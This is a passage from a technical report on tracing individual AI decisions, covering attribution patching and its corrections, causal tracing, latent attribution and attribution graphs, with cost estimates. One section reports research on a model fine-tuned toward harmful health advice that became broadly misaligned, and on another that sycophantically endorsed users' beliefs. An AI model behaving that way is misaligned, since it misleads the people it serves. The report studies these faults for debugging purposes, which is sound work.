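If *M* is smooth, a Taylor expansion gives

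$$M(a+\delta)=M(a)+\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta+\text{remainder}$$

The gradient ∇*M* gives the slope of the output measure in each direction, and *H*, the matrix of second derivatives, describes its curvature. Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term:

$$\hat{\Delta}=\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$$

For every component, two ordinary runs give δ, and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to get gradients, gives ∇*M*. Multiplying δ by ∇*M* replaces a patched run.

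The estimate is exact if *M* is a straight line between *a* and *a* + δ, but it can be badly wrong if *M* curves. Suppose an activation is 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run, and the later layers turn it into a probability of $1/(1+e^{4-6a})$. The probability rises from 0.02 to 0.88.

| Method | Effect of restoring the activation |
|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.86 |
| Attribution patching | 0.11 |
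| Attribution patching with the second-order term | 0.41 |
| Five smaller second-order steps | 0.89 |

Attribution patching misses most of the effect because the curve is nearly flat at the starting point. The estimate would be exact if the team measured log-odds instead, because here they are linear (6*a* − 4). In a real network, the later layers can make the log-odds nonlinear too.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that the curvature comes mainly from the response of the rest of the network, rather than from the patched neuron's own activation function. Across three families of models, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron, and the two were almost uncorrelated (*r* = 0.04). A correction based on the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750 per cent, which was worse than no correction.

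One remedy is to add the second-order term for the whole network. Writing out the full Hessian *H* would be impractical, but the formula needs only the product *H*δ, which a second backward pass gives directly. For large replacements, the method splits the change δ into several steps and recalculates the slope and curvature at each one.

Zhang and Wang then compared the estimates with exact patching for the five attention heads that had the largest effects on each task. These are some of the average errors, as a percentage of the range of exact effects:

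| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, John and Mary | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2, John and Mary | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, John and Mary | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The first row shows the best result for a large model, an 82 per cent reduction in error. For Pythia-410M, a single step overshot and more than doubled the error. The last two rows matter most to the travel company because they test recalling a fact, which is closest to its own case. Attribution patching was already poor in those rows, and the correction reduced the error by less than a tenth.

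### Screening, flagging and correcting

Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, which compares the size of the second-order term with the first-order estimate:

$$\tilde{R}=\frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|}$$

A score near 0 suggests that the first-order estimate is sound, and a score near 1 means that curvature could change its size substantially or even reverse its sign. The activation in the example above scores 2.9. The procedure has three steps:

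1. Screen every component with attribution patching.
2. Flag the components whose reliability score exceeds a threshold.
3. Correct the flagged estimates with the second-order term.

One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by exact patching on the John and Mary task, but attribution patching understated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. Its score of 1.32 flagged it, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

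The score produces many false alarms. Zhang and Wang used it in Pythia-410M to find estimates that were off by more than 50 per cent. With a threshold of 0.3, it caught 89 per cent of them, but only 36 per cent of the flagged components had such errors. At those rates, the score would flag 40 out of 100 components, of which about 14 would have bad estimates, and it would miss about 2 others. The score worked much better when they excluded the quarter of components with the smallest replacements or the smallest true effects.

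They report that correcting only the flagged components in GPT-2 achieved 97 per cent of the full improvement with 28 per cent of the computation. It is unclear how much of that saving a team would see, because the score's numerator is twice the one-step correction, so anyone who has calculated the score for every component already has that correction for all of them. Flagging saves more when the flagged components then receive a five-step correction or an exact patch.

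The reliability score can also miss errors when the network is not smooth. In the two-unit network from the previous section, restoring both inputs together raises the output from 0 to 3. Attribution patching estimates a rise of 1, because $h_1$ is switched off at the starting point, so its slope there is zero. Its curvature is also zero, so the reliability score is 0 and the correction adds nothing. Many language models use smoother activation functions than ReLU, which makes this less likely, but checking is still necessary.

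*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) offers another way to correct the estimates. The method patches a small set of components exactly and uses their errors to adjust the estimates for the rest. It relies on three patterns: a few components account for most of the total error, the errors on one prompt tend to be in the same direction, and a component's error is similar across prompts for the same task. The method suits a single disputed answer, where a team would want to patch the leading components exactly anyway.

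### Two rankings of the same components

Another shortcut adds up what each component contributes directly to the output. *reward-lens* applies it to reward models, which score other models' answers during training. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the reward model's final hidden state, which is the sum of what all the components added. The score therefore splits exactly into one contribution per component, without the need for a gradient.

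An exact split into direct contributions was not a good guide to which components matter. For each of three qualities, *reward-lens* took one pair of answers, one preferred and one rejected. It ranked the model's 64 attention and feed-forward blocks by direct contribution, and then by the effect of replacing each block's output with its output on the rejected answer. It compared the two rankings by rank correlation, where 1 means they are identical.

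| Quality | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| **Mean** | **−0.256** | **−0.027** |

In the Skywork model, the feed-forward blocks of the last three layers made the largest direct contributions to the helpfulness score, but patching had its largest effects in the first two layers. *reward-lens* attributes the difference to redundancy, since other paths can compensate for a late block but not for an early one that all later layers depend on.

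Compensation may be part of the reason, but the experiment doesn't test it, and there are simpler explanations. A block's direct contribution leaves out its effects through later layers, so an early block will score low however much depends on it. The patching results may also be inflated. Replacing the first feed-forward block changed the helpfulness score by 30.3, while preferred and rejected answers differed by only 6.4 on average. Two answers to the same question usually differ in wording and length, so their states don't correspond token by token, and the swap may have pushed the model into states it wouldn't normally reach. Zhang and Nanda also note that GPT-2's first feed-forward block strongly influences the output whatever the task.

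The exact correlations mean little because the experiment used only one pair of answers per quality. But it does show that a component's direct contribution can't replace a patching result, and that a large patching effect in the first layers may have little to do with the disputed decision.

### Minimum controls for tracing one decision

A trace of one decision has no average over hundreds of prompts to smooth out accidents, so the controls have to come from repeated tests on the same case. For the wrong answer about the Space Needle, a team should do at least the following:

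1. **Reproduce the error.** Use the saved model and the full prompt, and confirm that the clean run favours "Portland" and the corrupted run does not.
2. **Test the software.** Copying a state from the clean run back into the same run should change nothing. Restoring the states at every token after one layer should bring back the whole clean output, because the later layers then receive exactly what they received in the clean run.
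3. **Change the comparison.** Repeat the trace with at least two other landmarks, and use noise only if no matched prompt exists.
4. **Look at each answer separately.** Record the logits of both cities as well as their difference.
5. **Patch in both directions.** Restore each leading component in the corrupted run and remove it from the clean run. Then remove the leading components together, in case one compensates for another.
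6. **Compare with random components.** Replace the same number of randomly chosen components from similar layers. If that changes the answer just as much, the trace has not found anything specific.
7. **Check for unnatural states.** Investigate normalised effects far outside the range from 0 to 1, and measure how far the leading patched states lie from ordinary ones.
8. **Confirm estimates exactly.** Run an exact patch for every component that the report will name, and for a few that attribution patching ranked low.

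A team could report that restoring the state at "Needle" after layer 14 recovered 70 per cent of the preference for "Portland" over "Philadelphia", compared with the question about the Liberty Bell. That result would not justify saying that layer 14 stores the error, or that editing layer 14 would correct it.

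## On which deployed models can causal tracing be used, and what has it found?

A team can trace a decision only if the model is a neural network and the team can read and overwrite its activations. The bank's tree ensemble fails the first condition, and a chat assistant that runs on another company's model fails the second. In models that meet both, researchers have traced some failures to particular layers, attention heads or concepts, mostly using test cases they built for the purpose.

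### Which models a team can trace

A tree ensemble has no hidden states that pass from layer to layer. Once trained, each tree takes the applicant's data directly as input and adds its own number to the total. An engineer could still replace one tree's output with its output for another applicant. If the tree adds 0.30 to the log-odds for a refused applicant and subtracts 0.10 for the other, the swap lowers the refused applicant's total by 0.40, whatever the other trees do. But subtracting one leaf value from the other gives the same figure, so swapping outputs adds no information. A bank is better off using exact TreeSHAP and rerunning the model on changed inputs.

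A company that rents a language model through an outside API can score the words of a prompt, but it can't see or replace the model's activations, so only the provider can trace the model. The company could trace an open model that makes the same mistake, but the result might not apply to the rented model, because models that behave similarly can work differently. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared three neural networks that make predictions from tables, each with an average accuracy between 85 and 86 per cent. The networks turned their internal states into predictions in different ways, and applying one network's rule to another's states lowered accuracy by up to 40 percentage points.

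A team that has a neural network's weights can use causal tracing on it, but may not be able to replay the original decision exactly. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) ran an open language model in a common 16-bit number format and found that a prompt's next-token probabilities depended on which other prompts the software processed in the same batch. The median difference was 0.003, but it reached 0.18 for one of 250 prompts. If "Portland" narrowly beat "Seattle" in the original run, a replay could produce "Seattle" instead.

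The last column of this table covers two methods for finding recognisable concepts inside a network. Both need an auxiliary model trained on that network's activations.

| Model | LIME and SHAP | Causal tracing | Latent attribution and attribution graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree ensemble | Yes, and TreeSHAP is exact | No, there are no hidden states to patch | No |
| Neural network for tables, held by the team | Yes, with LIME or KernelSHAP | Yes | Only with an auxiliary model |
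| Open language or vision-language model, held by the team | Yes, for words or image patches | Yes | Only with an auxiliary model |
| Language model behind an outside API | Yes, but roughly if the API hides probabilities | Only by the provider | Only by the provider |

### Neural networks for tables

A bank could replace its trees with a tabular foundation model such as TabPFN, a transformer already trained on a large collection of synthetic tables. The bank would give the model a table of past applicants with known outcomes, add the new applicant as another row, and get a prediction in one pass, without further training.

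Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, traced TabPFN-2.5 on synthetic data with the target *a* × *b* + *c*. They corrupted the input, restored the model's entire internal state after one layer, and recovered about 100 per cent of the clean prediction, whichever layer they chose. They consider this consistent with a highly distributed representation. But restoring the entire state after one layer recovers the clean prediction in any network, so the test confirms that the patching software works but cannot show where the computation happens.

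Gupta and colleagues also tested single attention heads in a version of TabPFN-2.5 with 18 layers, each with three heads that exchange information between columns. When they restored one head at a time, the best result across the layers was similar for each of the three head numbers, between 0.20 and 0.23 standard deviations. But removing Head 2 in the first layer changed the output by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times as much as removing any other head.

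On a second synthetic dataset, where the target was the square of the sum of 50 columns, removing Head 2 in layer 16 had the largest effect of any head, at 0.074. Removing Head 2 in the first layer had an effect of 0.066. The researchers tentatively suggest that Head 2 operates deeper in the network on harder tasks, but heads in different layers have separate weights even when they share a number. A simpler reading is that the first-layer head mattered on both tasks and the layer 16 head also mattered on the harder one. All these effects are small, and neither dataset resembles a bank's.

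Restoring clean heads in late layers sometimes moved the prediction further from its clean value. In one case on the second dataset, it moved by a quarter of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. The researchers think the two runs had diverged too much by those layers for a clean head to be compatible with the rest of the corrupted run.

A less demanding way to look inside a network is to train a simple model, called a probe, to predict some quantity from the activations. Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, used probes on an earlier version of TabPFN and could read the product *a* × *b* from its middle layers. This means the product is present in those layers, but an intervention is needed to show that the prediction depends on it.

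### A prediction that works like a vote

Biloš and colleagues ran interventions using real data. They studied TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra on 49 classification datasets, two of them about credit. In TabPFNv2, attention at layer 9 concentrates on a few past rows. The researchers used those attention weights to take a weighted vote over the rows' known outcomes, and the result had an average correlation of 0.89 with the model's predicted probabilities. When they made the attention uniform across all past rows, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, which is what a model would get by always predicting the most common class.

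This could help in a dispute. If layer 9 puts a weight of 0.6 on one past defaulter, 0.1 on another and 0.3 on people who repaid, the vote gives the new applicant a default risk of 0.7. The bank can then look up the two defaulters and check that their recorded outcomes are correct. Recording errors can affect predictions. Flipping the labels of the 15 per cent of rows most similar to the others reduced TabPFNv2's accuracy by 3.7 points.

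The vote is an approximation that met the researchers' standard of faithfulness on 40 of the 49 datasets and did best when there were few classes. They present it as a description of the model's input-output behaviour rather than its internal computation. Before relying on the vote, a bank would have to check that it matches the model's output for that applicant.

TabICLv2 has redundancy that removing one component at a time can miss. It has 12 blocks that compare rows. Removing any one of them lowered accuracy by less than 3 percentage points, but making attention uniform in all 12 lowered it by 29 points.

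A large effect also doesn't show that a component is the only source of information about the outcome. When the researchers zeroed an early part of TabICLv2 that compresses the columns, final accuracy fell by 28 points. But a new probe trained on the damaged activations still classified 75 per cent of rows correctly, compared with 81 per cent before the damage. Most of the information had survived, but the later layers could no longer use it.

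### Tracing a failure to obey

Causal tracing suits language models better, because the standard methods were developed on them. Rana studied a common complaint, that a model uses a word after the user has told it not to. Rana asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with one-word answers, such as what the capital of France is, and forbade the obvious answer. The model used the forbidden word in 5 per cent of samples when it had been unlikely to say it without the ban, and in 44 per cent when it had been very likely to.

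For 250 of the questions, Rana ran the model with and without the prohibition. Rana then took the hidden state at the position where the answer begins and copied it from the run without the prohibition into the run with it, one layer at a time. This had no effect up to layer 17. Where the model had obeyed, replacing the state after layer 26 raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.24, and replacing it after layer 27 raised it by 0.38. Where the model had disobeyed, the replacement lowered the probability, by as much as 0.15 at layer 24.

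Layer 27 is the model's last layer, so replacing its state must reproduce the output of the run without the prohibition. The 0.38 figure for that layer is therefore just the average amount by which the prohibition had lowered the word's probability. The results for earlier layers are more informative because they show that the prohibition affects this position only from about layer 18 onwards.

The fall in probability means that the prohibition had made the forbidden word more likely. That isn't typical of failures, because Rana chose the 250 questions to cover all levels of initial probability equally. In the full set, most failures involved words that the model was already very likely to say, and for those the prohibition lowered the probability by 0.19 on average. It raised the probability in only 27 per cent of all failures. A company investigating a broken rule can check whether its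 case belongs to that minority, without patching, by comparing the word's probability with and without the rule.

Rana also tested whether the model fails because it attends more to the forbidden word than to "Do not". This pattern appeared in 90 per cent of failures but also in 93 per cent of successes, so it does not explain the failures. An investigator who examined only the disputed answer would probably have found the pattern and stopped looking. Any internal sign that seems to explain a failure needs to be checked against similar cases that the model got right.

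In the first version of the study, the patching code mistakenly reused a stored state that earlier patches had altered. Rana reran every experiment and added a check that patching nothing leaves the output unchanged. An incident team under time pressure could easily make the same mistake.

### Using SHAP to choose where to patch

Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, used SHAP and activation patching on the same decisions. They gave two open language models sentences such as "John studied hard, so he was ___ to pass the exam" and asked them to choose between "able" and "unable". Changing only "so" to "yet" changes the right answer, so the two versions make a good pair of matched prompts.

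SHAP values for the words showed that "so" and "yet" had a strong influence, and that their effect depended on the verb. The researchers therefore patched only at the connecting word and at the last token of the prompt. In LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, patching attention outputs at "so" or "yet" changed the answer in early and middle layers. At the last token, patching the output of the whole layer began to flip the answer at around layer 15. This suggests that the model picks up the meaning of the connecting word early and moves the result to the end of the prompt by the middle of the network.

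In a 32-layer model, choosing two positions this way from a 100-token prompt cuts the number of states to patch from 3,200 to 64. But an important state may sit at a token that SHAP scores low. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku often stored important information at line breaks and punctuation marks. When it wrote a rhyming couplet, for example, the words it was considering for the second rhyme were already active at the line break before that line. Deleting a line break may barely change the answer, so its SHAP value can be close to zero even when the state there matters. A team that uses SHAP to narrow the search should add the punctuation and the last token to its list.

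### Switching off the heads behind a medical error

In *CRAFT*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) traced two kinds of error in vision-language models that answer questions about medical images. In one, a misleading sentence in the prompt overrides what the image shows. In the other, the model gives a diagnosis when it should answer "I don't know" because the relevant part of the image is missing.

To trace the first error, Zhu and colleagues ran each case with and without the misleading sentence, then restored one layer at a time to its clean state to find where the sentence had its effect. This step is open to Jiao and colleagues' objection that restoring a clean state may simply remove the conflict. But Zhu and colleagues then switched off single heads with the misleading sentence still in the prompt. They selected only the heads whose removal reduced the error and left answers to ordinary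 questions nearly unchanged. They searched for the source of the missing-image error in a similar way, by weakening layers and then removing heads.

These are results for Hulu-Med 4B, one of the models they tested:

| Test | No change | Random heads off | Chosen heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a misleading sentence placed before the question | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| Follows a misleading sentence placed just before the answer | 98% | 99% | 70% |
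| Says it doesn't know when the image lacks the evidence | 38% | 45% | 65% |

The comparison with random heads makes this better evidence than a trace alone. However, part of the improvement in the last row could come from damaging the model in any way, since switching off random heads also led to more "don't know" answers. The chosen heads for the two errors were in different layers, so correcting one error would probably not correct the other.

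A hospital could not rely on switching off the chosen heads as a repair. When the misleading sentence came just before the answer, the model still followed it in 70 per cent of cases. In another model, InternVL3.5 4B, doing so raised the share of correct "don't know" answers only from 23 to 32 per cent. The researchers say that clinical use would need human validation.

### From heads to concepts

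A trace that ends at "head 5 in layer 14" shows an engineer where to intervene but not what the head represents. Sparse autoencoders are meant to help show what it represents. They are auxiliary networks that learn to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions, called latents, from a very large set. Many latents match a recognisable concept.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used latents to study two misbehaving models at OpenAI. One was a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, and which had begun to misbehave in unrelated ways as well. The other sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. The method has four steps:

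1. Find prompts to which the model sometimes responds well and sometimes badly, and collect a good and a bad completion for each. The researchers used 35 pairs for the first model and 148 for the second.
2. Estimate how much each latent contributed to each completion.
3. Subtract the good completion's score from the bad one's, average over all the pairs, and keep the 100 latents with the largest differences.
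4. Steer with each of those latents, by adding it to the activations or suppressing it, and count how often new completions are bad.

The score for latent *i* at token *t* of the prompt is

$$\delta_{i,t}=-\,(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\bigl((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\bigr)$$

Here $a_t$ is the activation, $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts, and $d_i$ is the latent's direction. The gradient $g_t$ measures how the loss changes with the activation, and the loss is lower when the completion is more probable. The score estimates how much the loss would rise if the latent were set to its average level. Attribution patching uses the same first-order estimate, which is less accurate on curved functions. An exact calculation is impractical because the researchers' autoencoder typically has two million latents.

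For example, a latent might be 3 above its average, with a gradient along its direction of −0.5 for the bad completion and +0.2 for the good one. Its scores are then 1.5 and −0.6, which means the latent made the bad completion more likely and the good one less likely. The difference between the scores is 2.1.

### Why this explains a habit and not one answer

Both completions in a pair follow the same prompt, so the activations at the prompt's tokens are identical, and only the gradients differ. The model gave a bad answer one time and a good one another time because the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so no internal state at the prompt can explain the difference. Latent attribution finds what made bad answers likely in general, but not why one customer received one.

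Dupre la Tour and Mossing average over tokens and prompts to remove noise from particular wordings, so the result describes what the bad completions have in common rather than any single completion. If the travel assistant answers "Portland" in 30 of 100 reruns and "Seattle" in the rest, the company could use latent attribution to study its tendency to answer "Portland". If it answers "Portland" every time, the company has no good completions to compare with the bad ones.

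Many of the top latents for the first model were close to words such as "outrage", "fraudulent" and "immoral". In steering tests graded by GPT-5, suppressing many of the top latents made the misbehaving model behave better, or adding them made a separate, well-behaved model behave worse, by more than random latents typically did. The researchers also tested the 100 latents whose activity differed most between the misbehaving model and the well-behaved one, and fewer of those had an effect. Latent attribution found its candidates using only the misbehaving model, so it suits a team that has no earlier, sound version for comparison.

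The same latent ranked first in both case studies. Adding it to a well-behaved model increased misaligned answers by 53 per cent and undesirable endorsements by 40 per cent. The researchers call it the "provocative" latent because steering with it produces aggressive and incendiary text. Such text would score badly on almost any test of good behaviour, so the increases show only that the latent can cause both faults. Suppressing it in the misbehaving models is a better test of whether it caused them in the original completions.

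### Graphs of a single answer

Attribution graphs explain one answer at a time. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built them for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model. They trained a replacement model that imitates the original's feed-forward blocks using 30 million latents, which they call features. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which latents were active and how strongly each affected the others and the answer. They removed the weak connections, grouped latents with related meanings by hand, and tested the resulting explanation by changing those latents in the original model.

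In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed "Dallas" latents activating "Texas" latents, which helped to produce "Austin", along with a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas latents with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the intermediate step was real, because it could be used to predict a specific new answer.

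In a case closer to the travel assistant's error, the model was asked to name a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy and named a famous one that he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues had already found a group of "can't answer" latents that are active by default when the model answers a user's question. Latents for familiar names and known answers suppress this group. Karpathy's name weakly activated these "known answer" latents, although the model had not learned which papers he wrote. When the researchers inhibited the "known answer" latents strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

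That explains why the model named a paper rather than admitting ignorance, but not why it chose that paper. The travel company could ask whether its own assistant similarly recognised the name "Space Needle" and so answered instead of admitting ignorance. Even for Karpathy, the researchers conclude that they captured only part of the mechanism. They had to change the latents by much more than their normal range to get clear effects, and activating the "unknown name" latents was not enough to make the model decline a question about Michael Jordan.

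The graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts that the researchers tried, by their own estimate in March 2025. They also acknowledge that the published examples are successes and a biased sample. Several gaps come from the method itself:

- The replacement model doesn't match the original exactly. The graph includes "error nodes" for the difference, and nobody can interpret them.
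- The graph takes the original model's attention patterns as given. If the assistant copied "Portland" from a retrieved page, the graph could show the word's influence but not why the attention heads selected that page.
- The researchers choose the labels and groups, so two people could draw different simplified graphs of the same answer.
- An indirect effect in the graph may not exist in the original model, which is why the researchers treat changes in the original model's output as the most important test.

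### Use in live incidents

None of these studies starts from a decision that a customer, patient or regulator had disputed. Lindsey and colleagues come closest in that they examined a model the public was using, but they chose the prompts themselves. Dupre la Tour and Mossing debugged real misbehaviour, but they selected the models because of it. Zhu and colleagues inserted the misleading sentences and masked the images themselves. The evidence so far shows that tracing can locate some failures under research conditions, but not how often a team would succeed with a complaint that arrives without a matched prompt or a known cause.

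Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss some computations that matter for safety, so finding no problem would be only modest evidence that a model is safe. If a customer alleged that the travel assistant had treated her differently because of her nationality, a graph with no sign of nationality would not be enough to reject her complaint. The company would learn more by changing the nationality in her messages and running the assistant again.

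## What does an investigation cost, and in what order should it proceed?

Computing an explanation for one decision often takes only seconds or minutes, but finding the records, rebuilding the model that made the decision and choosing a comparison can take people much longer. A team should therefore begin with quick checks that have a good chance of finding the fault, and use causal tracing only if the repair depends on the result.

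### Counting the model runs

| Method | Example | Computation for one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Table, default settings | 5,000 model runs |
| KernelSHAP | 20 features, 100 background rows | 208,800 rows through the model |
| Causal tracing with noise | 48 layers, 12 tokens, 10 noise samples | 5,760 forward passes |
| Causal tracing with one matched prompt | 48 layers, 12 tokens | 576 forward passes |
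| Attribution patching | Any number of components | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass |

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output, and how long it takes depends on the model. A credit model that scores 100,000 rows a second takes 0.05 seconds to score LIME's 5,000 copies and about two seconds to score KernelSHAP's 208,800 rows. A language model that takes half a second per prompt needs about 42 minutes to run 5,000 prompts one at a time.

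LIME runs the model on 5,000 samples by default, but when the prompt is short, many of these are duplicates. Deleting words from the five-word question "Where is the Space Needle?" can produce only 32 different versions, so a team that stores and reuses the model's answers needs only 32 runs.

### Check the package defaults first

By default, KernelSHAP uses 2,048 coalitions plus twice the number of features, according to the SHAP documentation, so 20 features give 2,088. The software fills in each coalition's absent features from all 100 background rows, which produces the 208,800 rows in the table. The 2,088 coalitions are only 0.2 per cent of the 1,048,576 possible. The bank's five columns form 30 coalitions besides the empty and full ones, so KernelSHAP can cover them all with 3,000 rows.

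For larger problems, the same documentation suggests using a single reference row or a K-means summary. A single row would reduce the number of model runs for 20 features to 2,088, but it would also change what the prediction is compared with.

Another default can change the answer without changing the amount of computation. Since version 0.47.0, KernelSHAP has kept only ten features unless the analyst asks for more. With 20 features, the software divides the whole gap between the prediction and the baseline among at most ten of them and gives the others zero. An analyst may therefore report that postcode contributed nothing when the software had simply dropped it. Setting feature selection to `num_features(20)` avoids this.

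The LIME package shows ten features by default for tabular data. According to its documentation, the default surrogate is ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients but doesn't remove any. LIME picks the features in a separate step, and the procedure for that step changes when the analyst asks for more than six. Asking for seven features instead of six could therefore change more than one entry in the list.

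### The cost of explaining trees

Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, give the cost of the original path-dependent TreeSHAP algorithm for one case as proportional to

$$T\,L\,D^2$$

where *T* is the number of trees, *L* the number of leaves per tree and *D* the maximum depth. For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, that is about 2.3 million steps, ignoring constant factors.

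The interventional version, which suits disputes better, compares the case with every background row. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) gives the `shap` package's computation for one case and *m* background rows as proportional to *m T L D*. With 100 background rows, the same model needs about 38 million steps, which is still a small job for an ordinary computer.

Deep trees take much more computation to explain because they have more leaves as well as longer paths. In one benchmark in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, trees limited to a depth of 6 averaged 64 leaves, and trees limited to a depth of 16 averaged about 3,703. By the formulas above, explaining each deeper tree takes about 410 times as much computation with the path-dependent version and about 150 times as much with the interventional one.

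*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* removes most of the dependence on depth by calculating the Shapley value in another way. Suppose each of the other features is known with probability *p*, and let $m_i(p)$ be the average amount that feature *i* then adds. The Shapley value is the average of this amount over all values of *p*:

$$\phi_i=\int_0^1 m_i(p)\,dp$$

In the earlier three-feature refusal, payment history adds 0.10 alone, 0.20 with savings, 0.15 with loan size and 0.25 with both. So

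$$m(p)=0.10(1-p)^2+0.35\,p(1-p)+0.25\,p^2=0.10+0.15\,p$$

and the integral is 0.175, the same value that the six joining orders gave. For trees, the new algorithm evaluates the function at eight fixed values of *p*. In tests, eight were enough to reach the limit of single-precision arithmetic, even for deep trees. On 12 XGBoost benchmarks it ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor.

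XGBoost's developers have merged this code for the release after 3.2.0. The `shap` package calls XGBoost's own code for path-dependent values, so upgrading XGBoost can change the algorithm that computes a team's SHAP values even if `shap` stays the same. The values should agree apart from rounding, but a team should record the versions of both packages.

*WOODELF-HD* computes the interventional version by processing the background rows once and reusing the result for every case. With trees of depth 12, it explained a large fraud dataset in under 2 minutes, while its predecessor took 58. That would help a bank that has to explain a year of refusals, but not necessarily one that has to explain a single refusal. By the published formulas, with trees of depth 6 and 100 background rows, the preparation alone takes more steps than the `shap` package's whole calculation. With 10,000 background rows,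 the new method needs about a fifth as many steps as `shap`.

A bank that wants a large comparison group should also check how many rows the software uses. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) reports that `shap` limits the interventional version to 100 background rows. If so, the bank can still use more rows by averaging the values from several batches of 100.

### The cost of tracing

A causal tracing sweep over 48 layers and 12 tokens restores 576 states, one per forward pass. Meng and colleagues repeated each corruption with ten samples of noise, which raises the count to 5,760 passes, not including the clean run and the corrupted runs without restoration. Using one matched prompt instead of noise requires no repetition, so the sweep takes 576 passes.

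A deployed assistant's prompt is usually much longer than 12 tokens. If the company's instructions, the customer's question and a retrieved page total 3,000 tokens, the same sweep takes 144,000 passes, and each one takes longer. It makes sense to start by treating each of these three parts as a block and restoring all its states at one layer per pass, which takes 3 × 48 = 144 passes. The team can then trace single tokens in the block with the largest effect.

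Exact patching takes one pass per component, so testing small components takes many passes. A single layer of Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 feed-forward neurons and needs 14,336 passes. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* reduces this to two forward passes and one backward pass, but the team also has to allow for checking the estimates.

For one complaint, the best check may be to run exact patches on the components with the largest estimated effects. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* measured how many patches and how much time this takes for neurons on an already loaded model. On a subject-verb agreement task in Gemma-2-9B, 32 exact patches per layer reduced the average error to 1 per cent of the total effect in 0.43 seconds. On a factual recall task, which is closer to the travel assistant's mistake, the same accuracy took 5,664 patches and 21.84 seconds per layer.

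The paper's own method uses part of its budget to check a small sample of components with both large and small estimates. It then adds the median error in that sample to every unchecked estimate. With 256 exact patches per layer, this gave an error of 1.20 per cent on the factual task in 1.30 seconds. On Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, the factual task took 3.54 seconds per layer.

A team that has checked only the components with the largest estimates shouldn't use the errors in those estimates to adjust the rest, because the sample has to be representative. When the researchers applied the median error of those components to the others, the overall error rose in eight of nine settings.

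An incident team may not need the adjustment. Both methods found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects, and a report on one wrong answer will rarely name more than ten. The paper also describes corrections that carry over from one prompt to the next, but by its projections these become worthwhile only after hundreds or thousands of prompts.

Second-order corrections take more compute. For models with at least eight billion parameters, Zhang and Wang report that a single-step correction of every attention head across a task takes 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours, compared with about 25 GPU-days for Integrated Gradients. Their tasks had 50 to 200 prompts, so one prompt would take from under a minute to about half an hour of GPU time.

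### Costs that the counts leave out

These timings don't include loading the model or preparing the pair of prompts, both of which have to be done when investigating a complaint. The computing benchmarks don't measure staff time, so the rest of this part is a recommendation.

The team should first check what access it has to the model. If an outside company provides the model, only that company can trace it, so the team should ask before any incident what the company will keep and whether it will investigate on request.

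The team also has to rerun the model that made the decision. A model with the same name may have different weights a month later, and small numerical differences in the serving software can change a close result. The bank and the travel company would need these records:

| Record | Loan decision | Chat answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The row the model received and the source records behind it | Every token of the prompt, including instructions and retrieved pages |
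| Model | The saved model file and the decision limit | The weights or the provider's exact version, and the number format |
| Output | The estimated risk | The answer, sampling settings, random seed and probabilities of likely tokens |
| Comparison | The background rows or the query that selected them | Any second prompt the team used |
| Software | Versions of the data scripts and explanation package | Versions of the search index and serving software |

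Missing records can rule out some methods later. LIME for tables, for example, needs the training data or a summary of it, including the mean, range and spread of each column. A bank that deletes old training data should keep at least that summary. Records like these contain personal information, so the bank must also decide who may read them and how long to keep them.

Storing activations is usually a waste because the team can recompute them from the prompt. A 3,000-token prompt takes a few kilobytes, while its hidden states take nearly 2 gigabytes at 16 bits per number in a model with 64 layers and 5,120 numbers in each hidden state.

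Building a matched prompt can take several attempts, because the first landmark the travel company tries may have a name of the wrong length or produce the same answer. Someone who knows the network then has to choose the measure, run the controls and interpret the map. A person who can run `shap` in an afternoon may have no experience with these steps.

The current tools reduce the programming but leave those choices to the team:

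| Tool | What it does | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| `shap` | SHAP for trees and other models | Type of TreeSHAP, background rows and number of features kept |
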